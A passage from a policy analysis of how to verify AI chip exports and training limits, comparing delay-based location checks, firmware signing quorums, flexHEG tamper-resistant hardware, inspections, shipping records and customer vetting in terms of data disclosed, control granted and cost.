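A hypothetical example shows how much a verifier could infer from a chip's silence. Suppose 200 of 10,000 exported chips have been smuggled into China and never reply, while 1 per cent of the other 9,800 are offline on any given day for innocent reasons. The verifier would find 298 silent chips, about two-thirds of them smuggled. If it waited a month and only 0.1 per cent of the lawfully held chips were still offline, it would find about 210 silent chips, about 95 per cent of them smuggled. Now suppose the owners of a tenth of the lawfully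 held chips refused to answer on principle. Their 980 chips would also be silent, and only about one silent chip in six would be smuggled.

A right to stay silent therefore protects honest owners only if many of them use it. Most would have a reason to answer instead, because a "yes" does them little harm and keeps investigators away. As more owners answered, the silence of the rest would look more suspicious. Economists call this unravelling, and it can make reporting nearly compulsory even when no law requires it.

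Proposals differ widely on what should happen when a chip stops reporting or its user refuses a check. IAPS wants regulators to investigate chips that stop reporting. It also describes "region locking", which would disable a chip whose location nobody could verify. A milder version would slow the chip's connections to other chips until its owner explained the problem. CNAS would use operating licences against users who refuse a legally required check. The June text of the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's enrolment requirement would put pressure on the owner without disabling the chip.

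*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) goes furthest, proposing thousands of small security circuits throughout a chip, each of which stops essential functions unless it has recently received approval. To renew the approval, a circuit generates a random number, which probably travels through the owner to an authoriser, and the authoriser returns a licence. The design requires renewal because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a hidden chip with no internet connection. The owner could inspect and block every message, but blocking them would eventually stop the chip from working, so controlling the channel would be of very little use.

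If owners faced no consequence when their chips didn't reply, however, a location check could clear honest owners but would not catch smugglers, who would block the replies.

### Grace periods, later proof and inspection

The most promising compromises let the owner delay an answer or give it in another form. A grace period gives an honest company time to repair its network and, as the invented figures show, makes continued silence stronger evidence of dishonesty. The right length depends on the consequence of missing the deadline. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could stop working if its owner failed to install a firmware update within an adjustable period, such as three months. Three months would be generous for an owner with a connection problem, but a smuggler could complete a large training run in that time. If missing the deadline led only to a question from an inspector,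 a week might be enough.

Records of computation work well as proof even when the owner reports them late. In Shavit's system the hashes stay on the chip, so an owner can disconnect a site for months and still account for its work afterwards. Location is harder to prove later, because a chip cannot go back and exchange timed messages it missed. But replies before and after a gap can still limit where the chip could have been in between. If 5,000 chips answer from Johor in the morning and again in the evening, nobody has taken them to China, used them there and brought them back. A gap of two months would leave that possibility open.

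Inspection can settle the cases that remain. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends using delay-based checks first and turning to video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. It rates delay-based checks as "not invasive" and on-site inspections as "invasive", so an owner who values confidentiality may prefer the delay-based checks. The paper also suggests asking buyers at short notice to return particular chips. This is useful when a chip is missing, because the inspector doesn't have to find it and a buyer who has sold it to a smuggler can't return it.

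Shavit would similarly let owners choose between admitting inspectors to the data centre and removing the storage from the selected servers so that the chips could be sent to a neutral site. Inspectors would need only a small sample to detect a very large training run. A run of about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would occupy roughly 4,000 H100s for a year. If an owner had 100,000 chips, each randomly chosen chip would have nearly a 4 per cent chance of containing evidence of the run, so inspecting 60 a year would give about a 90 per cent chance of finding it. To catch a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, inspectors would have to examine more than 24,000 chips a year.

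Inspectors can also be deceived. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working copies of servers with false serial-number labels, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. A signed challenge would have helped, because a dummy server has no key to sign a response. The inspector could bring equipment to send the challenge and time the response, so the check would also work in a data centre with no internet connection. If a dummy secretly relayed the challenge to the real chip in China, the response would arrive too late.

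An owner with these options could refuse a daily message and still prove where its chips are, for example by allowing a visit or sending a few of them to a neutral site. If the owner refused every option, the verifier could reasonably treat that as much stronger evidence than a missed reply.

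## Who can check the chip, and who can change its rules?

The gateway in Johor lets an owner read every message a chip sends, but not see the circuits that produced it. Ruling out a hidden function requires access to the chip's design, its firmware and the finished hardware, which usually only the manufacturer has. Even after a thorough inspection, a firmware update can change what the chip does.

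### What outsiders can check

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source code | What the published program or circuit is designed to do | Flaws that readers overlook, and whether the chip really contains the published design |
| Reproducible builds | That the signed firmware came from the published source | Whether the source is safe, and the hardware that runs it |
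| An open root of trust, such as Caliptra | How the chip measures its firmware and signs statements | The rest of the chip, and whether the manufacturer built the design faithfully |
| Physical inspection of sampled chips | Whether those chips match the design | Flaws in the design itself, and changes to chips outside the sample |
| Network monitoring | When data leaves, how much and to which address | Functions that have not yet acted, and the content of encrypted traffic |

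Published code helps only if readers can recognise its flaws. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that an open design can hide subtle weaknesses, and mention suspicions that the NSA put some into two public encryption standards. The stronger example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers. The standard was public, but whoever chose its constants could also have kept a secret number that made the output predictable. Cryptographers pointed this out in 2007, but NIST didn't drop the method until 2014. The DES cipher is a weaker example because, although the NSA favoured a short key, its changes to the cipher's internal tables turned out to protect against an attack that was not yet public. Aarne and Petrie propose that designers justify every choice to experts from rival countries, who could question an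 odd constant even if they could not prove it harmful.

Firmware reaches the owner as machine code, which people can barely read. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published source gets the same file, bit for bit. If the file the owner compiles has the same hash as the manufacturer's signed file, the manufacturer added nothing to the published source before signing.

The owner still depends on the chip to report accurately which firmware it loaded. This report comes from the root of trust, the part of the chip that starts first and measures what loads after it. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that is now hosted by the CHIPS Alliance, an industry group. Outsiders can study how Caliptra handles keys and measurements, but it is only a small part of a processor, and a manufacturer could build it exactly as published and still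 add a circuit for spying next to it.

Physical inspection can show what the manufacturer actually built. Inspectors strip the chip layer by layer and compare images of the circuits with the design. This usually destroys the chip, so they can examine only a sample. If a batch contains *n* altered chips and inspectors pick each chip with probability *p*, the chance that they pick at least one altered chip is

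1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Aarne and Petrie suggest sampling one device in 1,000, which gives a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered devices. (Their footnote gives the right figure but mislabels the formula as the chance of sampling none.) If only 100 devices are altered, the chance falls below 10 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would mean sampling about 3 per cent of production. In a run of 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, inspectors would use up $90 million worth of chips.

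Sampling is therefore much better at finding a backdoor built into every chip than one aimed at a single customer. If an agency altered ten chips bound for a foreign ministry, it would have a 99 per cent chance of escaping a one-in-1,000 sample. Aarne and Petrie propose assigning finished chips to customers at random, so that an attacker in the factory could not predict which ones the ministry would get, and shipping them in tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors might also miss a change in a chip they did examine. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed that an attacker could weaken a random number generator by changing only the chemical treatment of some transistors, which left the visible wiring as designed. Other researchers later found a way to detect such changes with an electron microscope.

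### What outsiders can know about Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has published the source code of the Fleet Intelligence agent, so an owner can compare what the agent should send with the traffic leaving the network. The published code does not include the software on the servers that receive the data or the firmware that supplies the readings.

An owner cannot tell from the agent how long Nvidia keeps the records, which employees can search them, or whether Nvidia combines them with sales data or copies them to officials. Nvidia could reveal more by adopting the approach Apple uses for Private Cloud Compute, an AI service announced in 2024. Apple publishes the server software, and a user's device sends data only to servers that attest to running a published version. With a similar system, Nvidia's customers would know which program had received their records. Attestation would not prevent Nvidia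 from designing that program to pass reports to inspectors, because it would confirm only that the program was the one Nvidia had published.

Outsiders know even less about the firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites reports that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small processor cores. Some of them form the GPU System Processor, which reportedly "has full access to everything in the GPU". Nvidia seems to have used mathematical proofs to check some of its security logic, but customers cannot repeat those checks because the designs are generally proprietary.

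Attestation does not rule out undisclosed functions in a chip's firmware. Nvidia's service compares a GPU's firmware with Nvidia's own reference records, so a match shows that the chip runs firmware Nvidia approved. The comparison would expose firmware altered by an intruder, but approved firmware with an undisclosed function would pass.

### Why an update can change the rules

Suppose a cloud company buys chips in 2027 whose firmware only proves their identity and location. In 2029 the manufacturer signs a new version that also requires a new licence every month. The circuits are the same and every inspection report from 2027 is still accurate, but the company now needs permission to use its chips. Existing AI chips may already allow this kind of change. Petrie and Aarne give "a relatively simple example" of what an update could do, which is to make these chips seek occasional authorisation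 from the manufacturer or a regulator.

The company could decline the new version, but it would then miss later security fixes and perhaps support for new software. If it installed the update, it might be unable to go back. Many chips have rollback protection, which makes them reject firmware with a version number below a minimum stored in secure memory. This stops attackers from reinstalling versions with known flaws, but also prevents an owner from undoing a rule by reinstalling older firmware.

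Firmware that nobody could change would solve this problem, but its bugs could never be fixed. The alternative is to require more people to agree to each change. Caliptra's specification, for example, provides for a signature from the chip's owner in addition to the manufacturer's. If the owner's signature were compulsory, the owner could veto any new rule, even if that owner were a smuggler.

### How flexHEG would work

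Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) is a detailed proposal for sharing control of a chip's rules. David Dalrymple devised the original concept, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned three reports on it in 2025.

The first is a tamper-resistant enclosure around the AI chip, its memory and a second processor. Fine conductors in the enclosure's walls change electrically if someone cuts or drills through them, and a battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. If the sensors detect a breach, the enclosure erases the chip's private keys. It could also disable the chip permanently, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses. In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues keep this trigger separate from the second processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

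That second processor, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can inspect the data and instructions passing in either direction, sign statements about them, encrypt results and, in some versions, block work. Because it would be much smaller and simpler than a GPU, its designers could publish its design for outsiders to audit without revealing the GPU's trade secrets.

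The guarantee processor can check compliance locally, without reporting the chip's activity to a regulator. For example, a rule might limit training runs to 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Each guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations and attaches a log to every result it sends to another chip. The log has to list each chip separately to avoid double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A can leave out the 2,000 it has already counted and get the correct total of 3,000. The processors then compare the total with the limit and can stop the run before it goes over. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log for a million chips would take only about 30 megabytes.

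Some rules are impossible to check this way. A chip cannot detect whether someone using a model to find software flaws wants to repair them or exploit them. A developer might also split one large run into several and present each run's results as new data for the next. Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor to vouch for outside data, or the developer to wait, perhaps three months, before using it.

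The proposal leaves open who sets the rules. The chip's owner could set them and use the guarantee processor only to prove things to others. The owner could also make a binding commitment, a rule that even the owner cannot lift before a set date. At the other extreme, a quorum of states could sign one ruleset for every chip, or a government could issue licences to particular users. All of these arrangements could run on the same hardware, so an owner cannot judge the risk of overreach from the hardware alone.

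### What its designers said about abuse, and what they changed

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) discuss surveillance, misuse and security in an appendix to *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They would put flexHEG only in powerful data-centre chips, where they say it would be of limited use for controlling ordinary political activity. Under their proposal, no government acting alone could use it to spy on a chip or interfere with it. They accept that flexHEG could, in principle, make mass surveillance and control more efficient, but argue that a determined government could achieve much the same by restricting AI chip sales to licensed cloud companies and ordering those companies to watch their customers.

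They are probably right about what a government could learn, but watching customers through 50 cloud companies takes more effort than issuing a signed ruleset. The government needs many people at those companies to cooperate, and some may object or talk to the press, whereas a signed ruleset applies to every chip automatically. In 2025, Petrie and colleagues themselves wrote that whoever sets the rules can "very cheaply exert great power over the uses of the devices".

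The 2024 appendix proposes four protections against overreach. Governments could set legal or even constitutional limits on the rules. Chips could accept only updates signed by a quorum. Owners could be free to skip updates, though up-to-date chips might refuse to work with theirs. Owners could also have a permanent right to return to a baseline ruleset that limits only cluster size.

Petrie and colleagues concede in the appendix that the extra processor would give attackers another target and would have extensive access to the AI chip. They would therefore keep it simple, publish its design and test it thoroughly. The processor would send nothing out without the owner's permission and review, and could run in a facility with no outside connection. They also expect the enclosure to block some attacks that work on today's chips.

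The 2025 papers weaken several of these assurances. Dalrymple's original idea was a chip that enforced its rules so reliably that no authority needed to know who owned it or where it was. Permanent limits would have stopped later updates from adding a duty to report. Petrie and colleagues now consider such limits "most likely not feasible", at least in early versions. Someone would have to define "phoning home" or "backdoor" precisely enough for unchangeable code to recognise it, and the people with power over the rules might not agree to bind themselves. Petrie and colleagues also think early versions would need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a register of owners and locations. If owners had the right to return to a baseline ruleset and it contained a bug, nobody could make them install a fix.

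They conclude that the best way to preserve the original spirit is to use flexHEG only for verification, with no forced updates. A government could still order an owner to report, but the chip would keep working if the owner refused. This version is close to owner-controlled reporting, and owners who did not report would face the same suspicion.

### A three-of-five signing rule

Suppose five organisations each hold a key for signing firmware: the chipmaker, an American government laboratory, an American university, a European agency and a Singaporean one. The chip accepts an update only if at least three sign it. Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for a rule of this kind. The chip checks each signature against the list of authorised holders, ignores repeat signatures from the same holder, and accepts the update once it has counted enough valid signatures.

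A thief who steals one key cannot change anything. If each key had a 2 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year and the thefts were independent, the chance of losing three or more that year would be about 1 in 13,000, compared with 1 in 50 for a single key.

But the keys may not be independent. If the chipmaker is American too, three of the five holders are under one government, which could compel them all to sign the same update. The European and Singaporean agencies could not stop it. A limit of two holders per country would prevent this, although close allies might still act together. The holders should also store their keys on different types of equipment, because one flaw could otherwise expose several keys.

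The same rule lets three holders block an update. Suppose researchers find a bug that lets intruders read customers' data, and three holders refuse to sign the fix until the others drop an unrelated location rule. The fix has only two signatures, so every chip stays vulnerable. In general, if an update needs *k* of *n* signatures, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals will block it. (Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k*, which is one too few.) Requiring four of five signatures would make abuse harder but would let two holders block a fix.

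Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring fewer signatures for minor updates, such as changing a number within an agreed range. This would not help with most urgent fixes, because they change the code itself, and a chip cannot distinguish a genuine fix from a new rule labelled as a fix. If two signatures were enough for anything labelled as a fix, two key holders could change any rule.

Three holders could also sign an update that removes the other two from the list. The chip could require all five signatures for such a change, but then losing one key would make it impossible to ever replace a holder. And if an ordinary update can replace the code that checks signatures, three holders could use one to delete the five-signature requirement.

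Deadlock would be much more serious if the firmware expired. If updates were compulsory every three months, three refusals could eventually stop every chip. Aarne and Petrie would let fewer holders, perhaps only one, extend the life of the current version. A holder could also abuse this power by publicly agreeing to stricter rules while secretly extending the old version for its own data centres.

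### Safeguards outside the chip

A quorum does not protect an owner from a harmful rule that the holders willingly sign. For that, the owner needs institutions that can expose the rule, limit it or hear a complaint about it.

**A public update log** would make secret updates harder. The chip would accept firmware only with proof that its hash was in a log that nobody could alter unnoticed, so an agency could not send one company a special version without leaving a trace. Petrie and Aarne point out that secret updates are hard to rule out otherwise. A signature proves that a key holder approved an update, but showing that the holder approved no others would probably take evidence from every device that contains its key. The log would not show whether an update was harmful, so outsiders would also need the source code. For urgent fixes, the signers could publish the hash immediately and the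 source a few weeks later, to avoid showing attackers the flaw before owners had fixed it.

**Independent auditors** could examine what owners cannot, including Nvidia's servers, its proprietary firmware and the record of who searched the data. Their value depends on how much access they have and who appoints them. An auditor that Nvidia could dismiss would have a reason to avoid embarrassing it, and one that visited only once a year might miss a search made between visits. An auditor should not hold an update key, because it would then be reviewing its own decisions.

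**Expiry dates** protect the chip's owner only when they apply to the legal power to monitor, because the chip keeps working after that power lapses and monitoring stops. If the firmware expires instead, the chip stops working unless someone renews the firmware. Lawmakers may also renew a monitoring power, as Congress did in 2012, 2018 and 2024 with Section 702, which authorises surveillance of foreigners abroad. But the expiry of another surveillance power in 2015 helped push Congress to end the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

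Limits on data use should specify the permitted purposes and recipients and set a deletion date. The June text of the Chip Security Act does not do this. Deletion is the most reliable of these limits because it still protects owners if a later government changes the others.

**An appeal before a chip is disabled** would give the owner notice, the evidence and a decision by someone other than the accuser, while the chip kept running. A smuggler could exploit the delay, so the appeal would need a deadline, perhaps 30 days. If the chip needs a licence to run, the issuer can easily keep it running by extending the licence until the decision.

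If an enclosure destroys its chip within milliseconds of detecting a breach, the owner has no chance to appeal. If sensors wrongly triggered on 0.1 per cent of 100,000 chips a year, owners would lose 100 chips a year, worth $3 million at $30,000 each, and could only ask for compensation. An enclosure that showed signs of tampering but left the chip intact would give the owner time to explain. Petrie and Aarne think this is enough for verification, and would add self-destruction where the chip has to guarantee that its owner will obey a rule in future.

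### Doubts about tamper resistance and shared control

A quorum's rules would not bind anyone who could open the enclosure and disable the guarantee processor. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether states could break the best enclosures. A year later, Petrie and Aarne wrote that state attackers "can likely compromise" them, though nobody knows the cost per chip. They found only four devices on sale with the highest physical rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though an older IBM device had been broken.

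The rated devices protect small cryptographic processors. An enclosure for Nvidia's B200 would have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat, and any opening for air or coolant might give an attacker a way in. An imperfect enclosure could still be useful. If breaking one cost $50,000, a secret cluster of 10,000 unrestricted chips would cost an extra $500 million. But Aarne and Petrie note that a thief who wanted to extract a powerful AI model might have to break only one enclosure.

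Built-in flexHEG hardware would also arrive slowly. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would displace older chips in the most advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began serious work on it. Adding the parts to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker might find them easier to disconnect.

Persuading states to join may be even harder than building the hardware. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that governments could see a binding international ruleset as a violation of sovereignty. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse possibility, in which one state secretly finds a way around the rules and then refuses to sign the fix. Only that state could then break the rules, and the mere fear of this could keep others from joining.

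Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, because otherwise other members could vote to slow down a type of chip that mainly one country uses. If every member had a veto, no rule could be stricter than the most risk-tolerant member would accept. Aarne and Petrie argue that states might still cooperate if they saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race. That result comes from a simple model of two rival blocs, not from evidence of how governments have behaved, and it depends on assumptions about how much each bloc would gain by breaking the agreement first.

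The US government has little reason to accept a quorum in which China could block export controls aimed at China. It might share keys with allies, but that would not reassure a Chinese buyer. A cloud company in Malaysia might trust the arrangement more if a Malaysian agency held one of the five keys, but any three of the other four holders could still impose a rule that the agency refused to sign.

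## Could less intrusive methods do the same job?

If regulators could learn what they need without putting rules in chips, nobody would have to share control of those rules. Under the legal test of proportionality, a measure fails if another would serve the same purpose about as well and interfere less with the people affected. Chip monitoring can interfere by giving an outsider data, control or both. Location checks can help find diverted chips while giving outsiders fairly little of either. Customer checks are a better way to learn who uses the chips. The case for collecting evidence from the chip itself is strongest when the purpose is to enforce limits on large training runs.

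### Finding diverted chips

Chip companies used to have employees watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. This was expensive and open to abuse. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* compares alternatives that regulators could introduce within about a year. It rates on-site inspections as effective but too labour-intensive for routine use, and would keep them for high-risk exports. A video tour costs less, but a dishonest owner could stage it or fake it with AI. Delay-based checks are relatively cheap and nearly immediate, but provide little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

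Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reached a similar conclusion. It identified delay-based checks and physical inspections as the two best ways to verify a chip's location, and found in a cost-benefit analysis that delay-based checks were more cost-effective. But CSET thinks the most effective system would probably add a small number of inspections.

Other cost estimates make this ranking plausible. IAPS estimated that a delay-based software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) put the average compensation of an additional export-control official at $240,000 a year. If one official can carry out 50 inspections a year, visiting 500 data centres every quarter would take 40 officials and cost $9.6 million a year before travel. Two officials would be enough if location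 checks flagged only 25 sites each quarter. Most owners would then never have an inspector in the building, so the cheaper system would also be less intrusive for them.

The software is only part of the cost. CBO expected the Chip Security Act to create work for ten officials, who would write rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. This figure excludes spending by exporters and chip owners. An industry letter quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* warned that legislation could "come at too great a cost" and asked for a review of technical feasibility first.

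Location checks also miss chips that are off, in storage or disconnected from the internet. According to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), CSET found that even under the best conditions, location checks could hardly place a chip more precisely than to within about 20 kilometres. That is too coarse to distinguish neighbouring data centres. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by small physical differences instead of relying on keys that an owner might extract, but they have tested this only on a small scale.

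Sales and shipping records can track chips before they are switched on. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the US government certify distributors and require them to use approved logistics companies. Digital waybills would make shipping documents harder to forge. If a shipment did not arrive on time, the logistics company would have to tell BIS, which could then check that buyer rather than every buyer. Officials would learn who bought the chips, how many they bought and the shipping route, but not how the chips were later used.

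Investigators have already used records to trace diversion. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit, combined trade, procurement and ownership records to map several routes into China, including the corporate structure behind a $4.6 billion chip importer. That importer was already under American scrutiny, so the records helped explain an existing suspicion rather than raise a new one. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, appeared to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported from Nvidia.

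Records miss a great deal, though. C4ADS found $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips routed through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The smuggled computing power in Epoch AI's median estimate would be worth nearly $20 billion at $30,000 per H100. The two figures cover different periods and routes, but those differences can't explain such a large gap. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and some valuable shipments had no recorded weight, freight cost or insurance.

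People inside a smuggling network may know what the documents leave out. In May 2026, the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay them to report it. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, an informant whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, update informants every 30 days and keep their identities confidential. The bill would also bar employers from retaliating against them.

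These protections would be hard to enforce against an employer in China, and a shell company with no assets would pay no fine, leaving no money for a reward. Rewards also work only if an insider decides to talk, so an absence of reports is weak evidence that a particular data centre still has its chips. They are a useful addition to other methods, and IAPS recommends them together with notification duties and software-based location checks.

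For chips already in use, the least intrusive method that would work at scale is probably to check each chip's approximate location and inspect when something looks wrong.

### When an inspector sees more than a signal

Replacing a technical check with a human inspection can increase what an outsider learns. An inspector walking through a data centre sees more than any location reply discloses, including how the operator connects and cools the servers, which customers' names are on the racks and how the security works. An inspection may also require staff lists, sales contracts or maintenance records.

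Hoefer, who opposes chip tracking, wants Congress to focus on "value, behavior, and intent", including who acquires powerful chips and how they use them. Better customer vetting might catch smugglers that a location check would miss. But a company's intentions and its use of chips are more sensitive information than the country where it keeps them, so his alternative could easily be more intrusive than tracking.

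Inspections have some advantages for the owner. They happen occasionally, staff can watch the inspector, and they leave no new software on the machines. The owner can also limit what the inspector sees. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a state may cover sensitive displays and log off computers before inspectors enter. A location service, by contrast, may check the machines of thousands of honest owners every day for years.

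Privacy also depends on who does the inspecting. *Near-Term Verification Methods* suggests that BIS could accredit independent auditors, who might confirm that the chips were present without disclosing anything else they saw. No such accreditation system exists yet. The report says BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and that even the $450 million the administration requested for fiscal year 2027 would not fully close the gap. For that reason, the report favors methods that private companies can help carry out. Relying on companies would limit what the government collects, but could give a supplier such as Nvidia more information about its customers.

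The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that this arrangement is a protection because companies would hold the location data and alert officials only to credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The June 2026 text does not guarantee this, because it lets the Commerce Department keep its own record of each chip's location and user.

### Knowing who uses the chips

Even a perfect location check or detailed activity data would not show a regulator who was renting a chip. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (February 2026) called remote cloud access a "path of least resistance" for organisations that export controls are meant to exclude.

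The cloud company is much better placed to know, because it already has a contract, a source of payment and a record of how many chips each customer rents. *Near-Term Verification Methods* recommends stronger know-your-customer checks, in which exporters use software to search corporate filings for links between a buyer and restricted organisations. Sellers and cloud companies could also compare a customer's declared use with its line of business. If a company registered as a furniture importer ordered 2,000 GPUs for "medical research", the seller would have good reason to ask questions.

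These checks require identity documents and details of ownership, which are more personal than a chip's location. But customers already give much of this information to cloud companies, which can usually keep it private unless officials have a specific question. Regulators would not need a permanent connection to the chips or any control over them.

The main weakness of customer checks is that a dishonest customer can hide its owners. If three shell companies with the same Chinese parent each rented 300 H100s from a different provider, each would fall below the threshold of about 760 in BIS's remote-access rule. Only ownership records connecting the three, not activity data from the chips, would show that the parent had rented 900. A customer might also pass its checks and change hands a month later, so the IAPS report treats vetting before export as a preventive screen rather than ongoing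 supervision. Cloud companies would need to repeat the checks, particularly when a customer's use grew quickly.

A cloud company could be dishonest. An inspector could compare its invoices with its contracts and bank payments, but would then see honest customers' records too. An employee who knows that a customer is a front could identify that account, which would allow a narrower search. But an informant who copies the whole customer database exposes every customer in it. American law already gives people some protection when they pass trade secrets to officials in confidence to report a suspected crime, so a company could not rely on secrecy agreements to stop such reports.

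A published AI model can sometimes provide evidence about the hardware behind it without any monitoring of its developer. In November 2026, Will Depue of Unemployment Labs described a way to identify the type of GPU that generated a model's starting weights. Software fills the weights with pseudorandom numbers before training, and the GPU divides this work among its processing blocks. Hopper chips have 132 blocks and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, so they arrange the numbers differently, and traces of the arrangement can survive training.

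Depue searched about six trillion combinations of starting values and hardware, according to Fakti's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets*. He exactly reproduced 445 rows of the starting weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model, on a Blackwell B300 but not on an older H100. His results also matched the developers' statements for all 24 models with disclosed hardware. He found signs of Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies.

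This reveals only what the developers had already published, even if they did not realise what the weights contained. Its uses are narrow, though. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* explains that the analysis does not show where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone broke export rules. The method also cannot be used on a company that keeps its weights private.

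### Checking limits on training runs

A regulator can sometimes rule out a very large training run by counting chips. If the Johor company's 5,000 chips were H100s, they would need about 117 days at full speed on 8-bit numbers to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A regulator with reliable sales records could therefore conclude, without any activity data, that the company had not passed that limit in a three-month run on its own chips. A company with fewer than about 1,600 H100s could not reach the limit in a year.

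Cloud invoices allow a similar calculation. At full speed, 10<sup>26</sup> operations take about 14 million H100-hours, so a customer who has paid for fewer cannot have completed such a run on those chips alone. The cloud company could check this in its billing system and give the regulator a yes or no. Both methods would miss smuggled chips and other chips the developer owned or rented elsewhere.

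Regulators can learn little about the largest developers from either method. A company with 100,000 H100s could pass the limit in about six days at full speed, but it might be using the chips to answer customers' questions instead. To find out, auditors could interview staff and examine code and training logs. They would learn much more than whether a training run passed the limit, perhaps including the methods that make the developer's models better than its rivals'. A signed total from the chips would reveal far less, so hardware-based monitoring could be less intrusive here if it worked.

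Until chips have meters that can reliably record such a run, however, a regulator would probably have to combine chip counts with selective audits of the largest developers. Informants would also help, since a run that occupies thousands of chips is hard to hide from the people who operate them. But the Senate's reward scheme covers export violations, not breaches of a limit on training.

Chip counts also require an accurate register. Rehman wants the Commerce Department's optional record of chip locations and users to become compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty. That could spare small owners from activity monitoring, but it would give data collected to stop smuggling a second purpose, which is what critics of mission creep fear. If legislators want that second use, they should therefore authorise it explicitly.

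### Heim's caution and the replies to it

Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, warned against too much enthusiasm for hardware-enabled mechanisms in a 2024 essay, *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*. He argued that policymakers should decide what assurance they want, and against whom, before choosing a mechanism. New hardware takes years to replace old chips, a determined owner may defeat it, and other methods may provide the same assurance. In 2023, he and Janet Egan proposed that cloud companies check the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of computing power.

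Supporters of location checks have answers to some of these objections. A check that can run on existing chips does not have to wait for new hardware. It can also be useful without being secure against every attack because, according to AI Frontiers, an early warning would let BIS act faster and choose its targets better. O'Gara and colleagues add that location evidence could make compliance easier for honest owners.

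The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that without location checks, BIS must choose between broad restrictions and large-scale smuggling. Any test of proportionality should take account of the harm a ban does. According to Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, the United States had extended some form of AI-chip restriction to all but 18 countries by January 2025. A buyer may well prefer disclosing the chips' location to being denied them altogether. But BIS has more options than the Action Fund suggests, since it can also use records, customer checks and inspections, and the government abandoned its broadest restrictions without first requiring location checks.

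Heim's later work still includes hardware evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Heim co-authored in 2025, describes six largely independent ways for states to check compliance. Only one depends on security features built into the chips. Two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If one method failed or a state distrusted it, the others could still detect a violation. But using several methods means collecting more data, so the case for using all six is much stronger for a treaty on dangerous AI than for a routine check on exported chips.

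His advice to start with the purpose is sound, and it applies most strongly against collecting detailed telemetry to enforce export rules. Minute-by-minute utilisation data does not help show that a chip is outside China, and it cannot identify the customer. A regulator can ask directly for the chip's location or the customer's identity.

### The methods compared

The entries on control assume that no separate rule lets officials disable a chip after a failed check.

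| Method | Purpose it serves | Data disclosed | Control granted | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based location check | Finding diverted chips | Chip identity, time and rough location | None over the chip | Under $1 million for the system, by IAPS's estimate; officials and compliance cost extra | Misses chips that are off, stored or offline |
| On-site inspection | Finding diverted chips; auditing large training runs | Potentially the whole site, its records and its customers | Temporary access to the premises | High for each visit | Covers few sites, and owners may deceive inspectors |
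| Video inspection | Finding diverted chips | Whatever the camera shows | None | Lower than a visit | Owners can stage or fake the video |
| Sales and shipping records | Finding diverted chips; ruling out large runs by small owners | Buyers, quantities and routes | None over the chip; officials may block a sale | Moderate, mostly for sellers and shippers | Forged or incomplete documents, and little information after delivery |
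| Customer checks | Knowing who buys or rents chips; limiting the size of rented runs | Identity, ownership, business and amount rented | The seller or cloud company can refuse service | Moderate, and recurring if repeated | Shell companies and dishonest providers |
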